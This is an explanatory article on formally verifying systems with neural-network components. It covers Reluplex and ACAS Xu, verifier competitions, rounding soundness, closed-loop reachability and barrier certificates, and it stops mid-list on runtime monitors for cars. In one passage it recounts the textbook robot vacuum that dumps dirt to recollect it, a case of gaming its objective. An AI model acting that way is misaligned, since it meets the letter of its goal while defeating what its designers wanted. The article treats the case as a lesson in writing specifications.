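# Formal verification of AI systems that contain machine-learned components

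## The 2015 research priority and what it means to verify a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The field developed around hand-designed hardware and software, but many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The learned component is usually a neural network, which might detect pedestrians for a car or advise a pilot which way to turn. Verifying such a system means proving something about its behaviour with the learned component included.

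In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out the research agenda behind the letter and listed verification among its short-term priorities. It defined verification as any method that gives high confidence that a system meets stated formal constraints. It distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), which concerns unwanted behaviour in a system that does meet its constraints.

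### Neural networks, tests and proofs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It computes in layers of nodes. The input layer holds the data, say the speed and course of two aircraft. Each node in the next layer multiplies every value from the layer before by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If V stands for the values in a layer, W for its weights and B for its biases, the rule for hidden layer i is

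Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights and biases can compute its output for any single input. It is harder to prove that a property holds for all inputs.

A toy network in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference between testing and proof. It has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output. One hidden node computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first value minus the second. The specification to check is that the output always equals the input. A tester could try a million numbers, find that the specification holds each time, and still not know for certain that it holds for the next number. A proof needs two cases. If x is zero or more, the hidden values are x and 0, and the output is x − 0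 = x. If x is negative, the hidden values are 0 and −x, and the output is 0 − (−x) = x. These cases cover every number, so the specification always holds. If it were false, the attempted proof would have produced a counterexample, an input for which the specification fails.

### What a verification theorem leaves open

Unlike the toy theorem, theorems about cars and robots need assumptions about the world. Russell and colleagues gave their general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ is the environment assumption, which might cover the accuracy of the sensors or the grip of the tyres, and ψ is the specification.

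A system with a correct proof of this form can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, since the theorem then guarantees nothing, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrated the second problem with an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is designed to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be sound, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

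Further proof cannot close that gap, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues added that software engineers often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

### What the agenda asked for

Part of the request was for AI that runs on verified software. The main example was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program through which all other programs reach the hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Another example was HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to build high-assurance software tools from scratch. Verified software of this kind removes whole classes of bugs, but it does not stop a badly trained network running on it from misbehaving.

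Russell and colleagues also wanted proofs about the design of the AI system. They thought this most feasible for systems made of distinct modules, such as a predictive model, a state estimate and a learning element, where guarantees about the modules combine into a guarantee about the whole. They conceded that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare such designs. Where nobody can model the environment well, they suggested proving only that the system acts correctly given its knowledge.

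That last idea came from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They replaced the requirement "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", where a belief is an entry in the program's own store of facts. One of their cases is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person under rubble. They ran its program through a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution, and let the sensor report "person" or "no person" at random whenever the program asked. The checker proved two statements:

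- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- If it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

Neither statement mentions an actual person. To show that the robot really finds someone, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when one is there, that the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person might keep moving out of the robot's way.

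The example also shows how guarantees about components combine. A second robot lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved separately that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, on receiving such a message, eventually believes the person is free. If messages always arrive, it follows by logic alone that when the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Checking one robot at a time kept the number of executions manageable.

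Dennis and colleagues could state these theorems because their robots ran on short lists of hand-written rules with explicit beliefs, but a trained network contains no such list. In a self-driving car, the network is often the part that detects people, so "the sensors are correct", one line of φ in the rescue example, becomes the assumption that most needs proof. If it is false, the rescue robot can obey its specification and still conclude that the area is empty, leaving someone in the rubble.

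### Why learning makes it harder, and what statistics can offer

The correctness of conventional software is defined relative to a machine whose behaviour its designers know completely, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part. Russell and colleagues saw this as perhaps the most salient difference between the two verification problems, and they noted that the same ignorance is a reason to use learning. Designers train a component because they cannot write down in advance what it will meet, which also makes it hard for them to write down φ.

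The obvious alternative is statistics. Suppose a system fails on each run with probability at least ε, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all succeed is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for small ε is close to e^(−εn). To push that chance down to δ, and so claim a failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, a tester needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

runs without a single failure. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, and n comes to about 300 million.

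The value of ε matches the record of the average human driver, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes to be 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile. A self-driving fleet would therefore need roughly 300 million fatality-free miles to show that it is no worse. Published figures vary with the target and the method. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a slightly stricter rate and a safety factor of 2, and arrives at 844 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares a figure of 275 million from the research organisation RAND with 69 million from a Bayesian method, which also counts evidence gathered before the road tests. That reduction depends on how good the earlier evidence is.

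The formula assumes that each mile is drawn independently from the conditions in which the cars will later drive, but real miles are correlated. A car that copes with one wet junction at dusk will probably cope with the next hundred, because the same weights process nearly the same scene. In the extreme case where miles come in blocks of 100 that all succeed or all fail together, 300 million miles amount to only 3 million independent trials. They then support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times worse than the formula gives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* models such dependence and finds that failures increase the amount of testing required, and that consecutive failures increase it further. Independence between test miles also doesn't help if the roads change after the tests, or if engineers retrain the network and so replace the weights that were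 tested.

Bounds on learning itself are even more demanding. Learning theory provides "probably approximately correct" guarantees: with probability 1 − δ, the trained system errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. Such a guarantee has to hold for whichever function training picks. In the simplest textbook version, for a learner that makes no mistakes on its training data, this changes the ln(1/δ) term in the number of examples needed to ln(N/δ), where N is the number of functions that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so for δ = 0.05 the term can rise from about 3 to about 22 million. Sharper bounds exist, but Russell and colleagues complained that results of this type mostly cover somewhat unrealistic settings, such as independently drawn examples or a single agent that observes everything, and that even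 there they need prohibitively large samples.

A proof covers every input in a set, including rare ones, instead of relying on a number of test runs. Someone must first define mathematically both that set and the behaviour required on it.

### The first grants and the starting point

Later in 2015 the Future of Life Institute funded research on the agenda. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants, and a few of the teams worked on verification. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University was to receive $200,000 to reduce the effort of proving safety for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, 2016). Alex Aiken of Stanford University was to receive $100,813 for machine-checked proofs that inference algorithms obey the laws of probability (Future of Life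 Institute, *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*). Ramana Kumar of Cambridge was to receive $36,750 to study agents that must prove a modified version of themselves safe before switching to it (Future of Life Institute, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*). Stefano Ermon's project sought "certificates" of accuracy for probabilistic reasoning, which are mathematical objects that establish a property and are easier to check than to find.

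The three sums total about $338,000, or about 5 percent of the $6.5 million that Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists for the first round. None of the four project summaries mentions neural networks. The same round also funded a team at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, which argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately, and proposed testing self-improving systems against experience instead. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the 2015 agenda, also raised the possibility that good engineering standards might serve better than formal proof, or that proof might require too many resources when it was needed.

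Institute money helped produce an early result on training software. Training relies on gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error, and a bug in the gradient code is easy to mistake for noisy data or a poor model. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a training system written in the proof assistant Lean. In Lean, people write programs, theorems and proofs, and a small checker verifies the proofs. In a warm-up example of how this exposes errors, a programmer wants the slope of ln(1 + eˣ) but types 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim of correctness to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which no proof can establish for all x. The right-hand side is the correct formula.

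Selsam and colleagues proved that the full Certigrad system samples gradients that are correct on average. Training a small image model with Certigrad took only 7 percent longer per pass through the data than with Google's TensorFlow. The proof assumes that arithmetic is exact, although computers round, and that an unverified library for matrix arithmetic is correct. More importantly, it covers only the learning code, so a network trained with correct gradients may still have learned the wrong thing.

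*TorchLean* (2026) continues this line of work by letting users define, run and verify neural networks inside Lean, with a single formal meaning for all three steps. It addresses the serious risk that a certificate is valid for a slightly different computation from the one the user meant, for instance one that pads images differently.

Proofs about what a trained network does were much less advanced. Katz and colleagues reported that, before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. This is probably because, as in the toy proof above, each ReLU node has two cases, so a network with n of them can require checking 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 nodes and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid checking most of these combinations.

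## Proving properties of one neural network: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system reads sensor data about its own aircraft and an intruder, then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The neural networks that replace the table need less than 3 MB.

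The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

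Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Suppose each encounter queried the networks 100 times, with the queries spread evenly across them. Each network would then handle about 3.3 million queries, enough for a regular grid with only 20 values per input. The network's outputs between those grid points could still be wrong.

A specification for these networks pairs a region of inputs with a condition on the scores. Under property 3, for example, if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying fast towards the aircraft, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. In a verification theorem of the form "if φ then ψ", φ is the region and ψ is the condition. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists.

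### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU node is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once every node's state is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly, but the number of possible combinations of states doubles with each added node.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself and not just in the naive method. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check (here, by running the network on the proposed counterexample), but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

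The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not c" as 1 − c. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 if none is. A network that adds up n of these expressions outputs n only when all n clauses hold. One more ReLU per input rules out values between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero on that range only at the two ends. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast. The result concerns the worst case, so it leaves room for methods that work well on the networks people actually train.

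### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value is outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other values so that the equations still hold. Reluplex represents each ReLU node by two variables, its input and its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs a violation by changing one of the two values. Reluplex splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case for a node only when that node has needed five repairs.

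Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network whose equations give the output as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value |x|. They write that the output always equals the input, but that is true of the version in the previous section, which subtracts the second term. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
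2. The output must equal the sum of the two hidden values, so the first hidden value rises to 0.5.
3. The first node now outputs 0.5 on an input of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises the node's input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second node receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 satisfies the query and no split was needed. Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it runs. If a node's input can no longer be negative, the node must be active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the nodes was often enough to fix all the others as active or inactive.

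### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSat two each, and Z3 and CVC4 none. All eight queries had solutions, so this comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that none exists.

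Reluplex was tested on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500 when an intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a single network. Properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead, held on all 42 networks tested. Of the six properties that each concern a single network, Reluplex proved four, timed out on property 7 and found a counterexample to property 8.

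Under Property 8, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or give the all-clear. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already shown up in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The project later accepted this behaviour because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows only that a network violates its specification, so people had to decide which of the two was wrong. They decided it was the network for property 8 and the specification for property 2.

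### Proof by bounds

Newer verifiers first compute bounds on the output, and search through cases only if the bounds are too loose. A small example is the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The specification holds, because the true maximum is 1.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each node. Both hidden values lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval is too loose to prove the specification, even though the specification is true. It is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. It reaches 2 because the method treats the two nodes as independent, although x and −x cannot both be 1.

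Splitting the range at 0 fixes this. If x is zero or more, the second node outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The bound is 1 in each half, so the specification holds.

Linear bounds give the same answer without a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The output is therefore at most

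(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because both bounds still refer to the same input. For a node whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the general form of the line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program by pushing a whole set of inputs through it at once. AI2, a verifier from ETH Zurich, brought it to neural networks in 2018, using shapes called zonotopes, which preserve some of the dependence between nodes that intervals lose. DeepPoly, from the same group, stores a linear upper and lower bound for every node. CROWN, which another group developed at about the same time, carries such bounds through the layers, a technique called linear bound propagation. Its computation is mostly matrix multiplication, so it runs fast on graphics processors.

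Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting. The verifier computes bounds, and if they fail to prove the property, it splits the input range or the state of one ReLU node and computes tighter bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. If the specification above were "at most 0.9", splitting would never prove it, but testing x = 1 would refute it. The verifier α,β-CROWN also tunes the slopes of its bounding lines by gradient ascent and uses the constraints from each ReLU split to tighten the bounds.

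### The competitions

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an unsettled task, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

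α,β-CROWN won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in July 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks with no wrong answers. A team at Stony Brook University created this verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

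ACAS Xu has become an easy benchmark. Its competition version has 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled all of them. The tasks include property 7 and the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of the gain over Reluplex probably comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The table gives results from Ladner and colleagues for α,β-CROWN on six of the 2026 benchmarks. "Robustness" means that small changes to an image never change the network's answer.

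| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten advisory properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
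| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The tools performed worst on a new set of 60 robustness tasks for image classifiers. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 38. The set was meant to be hard, and it included 18 tasks that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in an earlier trial with a 1,000-second limit.

### Large networks, transformers and language models

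VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties allow changes that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved that none of these changes alters the classification. These proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of 18 chosen images, so they do not show how the network classifies other pictures.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet 77 of their 200 tasks remained unsettled. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, which are not made of two straight pieces as ReLU is. The benchmark also excludes tasks that a basic version of CROWN could prove. Even so, the transformers had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary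 test images correctly. The property allows each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result calls for caution because the designers had also removed most tasks with a known counterexample, so a faulty verifier that returned "proved" every time could get a perfect score on the remaining tasks.

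Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers are the most similar to a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden nodes then sorts these lists into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence with typos, changed words and rephrasings, and drew the smallest box that contains the lists for all the variants. The property holds if the network assigns the same class to every point in the box, and it failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

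These proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A new rephrasing could land outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside the box might not match any real sentence. Work on verifying text-generating models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, whose title describes a step towards verifying large GPT models. The competition had no benchmark for text-generating models.

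### Can rounding errors make a proof false?

The mathematics above treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. A verifier that rounds may dismiss a case that still contains a counterexample. The aircraft's computer also rounds, so it runs a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. Rounding matters more when the margin is small. If the maximum of |x| is 1, a proof that |x| stays below 1.5 has a margin of 0.5, but an error in the last digit could make the bound |x| ≤ 1 false.

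Reluplex itself can give wrong answers because of rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, measured the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rounding errors can then make a true property harder to prove, but cannot produce a false proof. PyRAT can do this on CPUs, whereas the leading tools get much of their speed from GPUs. Rounding inside the deployed network must still be handled separately, for example by adding an error term to the model.

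A verifier can also output a certificate for a small independent program to check. For the bound of 1 on |x|, the certificate could be the two lines (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The checker would confirm with exact arithmetic that each line lies above its ReLU and that the two add up to 1. This guards against both programming mistakes and rounding errors in the verifier. However, the certificate gets long after branch and bound, because it needs such an argument for every case.

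The competition does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal. The judges can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore have answers known in advance. One of them encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and a deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. Across the main track, the judges penalised 8 of the 13 tools for at least one answer. α,β-CROWN's single error came on a benchmark that the tool's own developers had designed to catch unsound verifiers, with counterexamples that are hard to find.

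Near the boundary of a specification, even the judges' check depends on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has overruled a rival's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the judges run the network on a fixed software version. Fixing the version makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they are still not mathematically certain because that software also rounds.

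### Is robustness a good stand-in for safety?

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. The property is popular partly because it can be stated without defining what the image shows. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", so researchers instead take a labelled picture and check whether the network gives that label to every picture within δ of it.

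Such proofs are limited because accidents rarely come from every pixel shifting by 1/255. Rain, glare or an unusual viewing angle changes an image far more, and a proof about one test image does not apply to the next scene. Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It labels only 57 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent of them that the label stays correct under every permitted change.

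Researchers have responded with more realistic sets of input changes. One benchmark covers images from a moving camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the camera moves only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 of its tasks. Those proofs cover realistic slants only if the second network draws them accurately, which is a new assumption about the environment.

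Robustness is still worth proving, since a sign detector that fails after an invisible change to the image is clearly defective. But it is a minimum requirement, and meeting it is weak evidence that a car will stop at the sign.

ACAS Xu avoids much of this difficulty because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Engineers can describe a dangerous situation in those terms and state which advisories are unacceptable. But each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory at a single moment. Whether following the advisories prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move between them.

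## Proving the safety of vehicles steered by learned controllers

A controller and the vehicle it steers form a closed loop, in which each output changes the vehicle's motion and therefore the controller's next input. ACAS Xu can give 100 advisories in a 100-second encounter, and safety depends on the whole sequence.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop under assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Encounters begin with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. A state is unsafe if the two are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation.

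Bak and Tran first added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Take a small set of unsafe states and an advisory that could have led there.
2. Compute exactly which states lead there within one second under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and discard those for which they give a different advisory.
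4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that unsafe set. If a path goes back beyond 60,760 feet, the system can get from a permitted start to an unsafe state.

The search usually found unsafe paths in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused them, so Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks. The aircraft still came too close to the intruder. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

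Random simulation is a poor way to find unsafe encounters between aircraft. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 unsafe ones on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This has limited practical value because even 1,000 feet per second, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof also covers only the version with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version.

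### Computing the reachable set step by step

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a set of initial states. They bound the controller's outputs over the whole set, compute the set of states the vehicle could reach at the next control step, then repeat the process from that set. If none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period covered. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used this approach to prove safety for networks inspired by the ACAS X family. When they relaxed their limits on how the aircraft could move, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

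The main difficulty is that over-approximations grow. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it by −0.5x, which halves the offset. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre. A verifier that stores only intervals records x as between −1 and 1 and the correction as between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds the two intervals and gets a new offset between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its interval extends 58 metres to each side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

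Linear bounds avoid this, as they did for |x|, by keeping the correction as a function of x. But real networks and physics are not linear, so some error enters at every step and carries over to the next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery system, cites this compounding as the reason such tools can only offer guarantees for a limited time.

The 2026 ARCH competition on neural network control systems applied four verification tools to 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than the image classifiers in the previous section. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

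| Benchmark | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows down |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges 100 times narrower |
| Aeroplane | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
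| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it only for starting ranges 40 percent as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

The tools settled the other seven benchmarks, although for one based on aircraft advisories they considered only two fixed ways the pilot might respond. The cart is hard, probably because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which gives errors 500 steps to build up. On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time".

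Progress from the previous year was modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases, some of them faster. Changing the controller can help more than changing the verifier. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

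Results can also depend on details of the model. A pendulum controller met its specification when it acted every 0.05 seconds, but failed when the tool immrax modelled it as acting continuously.

### Certificates that hold for unlimited time

A barrier certificate avoids the time limit. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state x. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

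- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing as the system moves.

To become unsafe, the system would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, and the third condition rules that out.

For example, one car follows another at a gap of g metres. The gap starts between 30 and 50 metres, and a gap of 5 metres or less is unsafe. The function B(g) = 10 − g is at least 5 in unsafe states and at most −20 in initial states, so the first two conditions hold. B is zero when the gap is 10 metres, and its rate of change is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the leader never drives slower than 20 m/s, and a network verifier proves that the follower's learned controller chooses at most 18 m/s at a gap of 10 metres, then B falls by at least 2 per second there, and the gap never drops below 10 metres.

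The verifier had to check the network at only one gap, instead of tracking its behavior over time. But the proof depends on the assumption about the leader. If the leader slows to 15 m/s, B can rise by 3 per second and the third condition fails. The example also assumes that the follower can change speed instantly. A realistic certificate must include speed as a second variable and allow for stopping distance.

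A Lyapunov certificate is a function that proves a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path. If a car should settle at a gap g of 30 metres behind the leader, (g − 30)² works as long as the car drives slower than the leader when the gap is below 30 metres and faster when it is above.

For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. They usually train it on sampled states, run a verifier, and retrain if a condition fails. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification by computing the training error from bounds over whole sets of states, so an error of zero proves that the conditions hold. The third condition takes the most work because the surface where B = 0 moves during training. They locate this surface by branch and bound, discarding regions where B cannot be zero.

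*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods that learn both a barrier and a controller assume full knowledge of how the system moves and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

Theorem provers can also guarantee safety without a time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents the VerSAILLE method. Engineers first use KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine computation with physical motion, to show that a vehicle stays safe forever if every decision comes from a certain permitted set. They turn that set into a specification, and an ordinary network verifier checks whether the network meets it. The guarantee applies to any network that passes. The ten ACAS Xu properties had no such proof connecting them to the aircraft's motion, so networks could satisfy many of them and still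 cause a near-collision.

### Overriding an unverified planner

A learned planner may be far too large for any of these proofs. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) leave the planner unverified and check each of its plans while the car is driving. Their goal is "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. Absolute safety is impossible because another driver can always ram the car.

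Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The monitor computes everywhere that other road users could legally go in the next few seconds.
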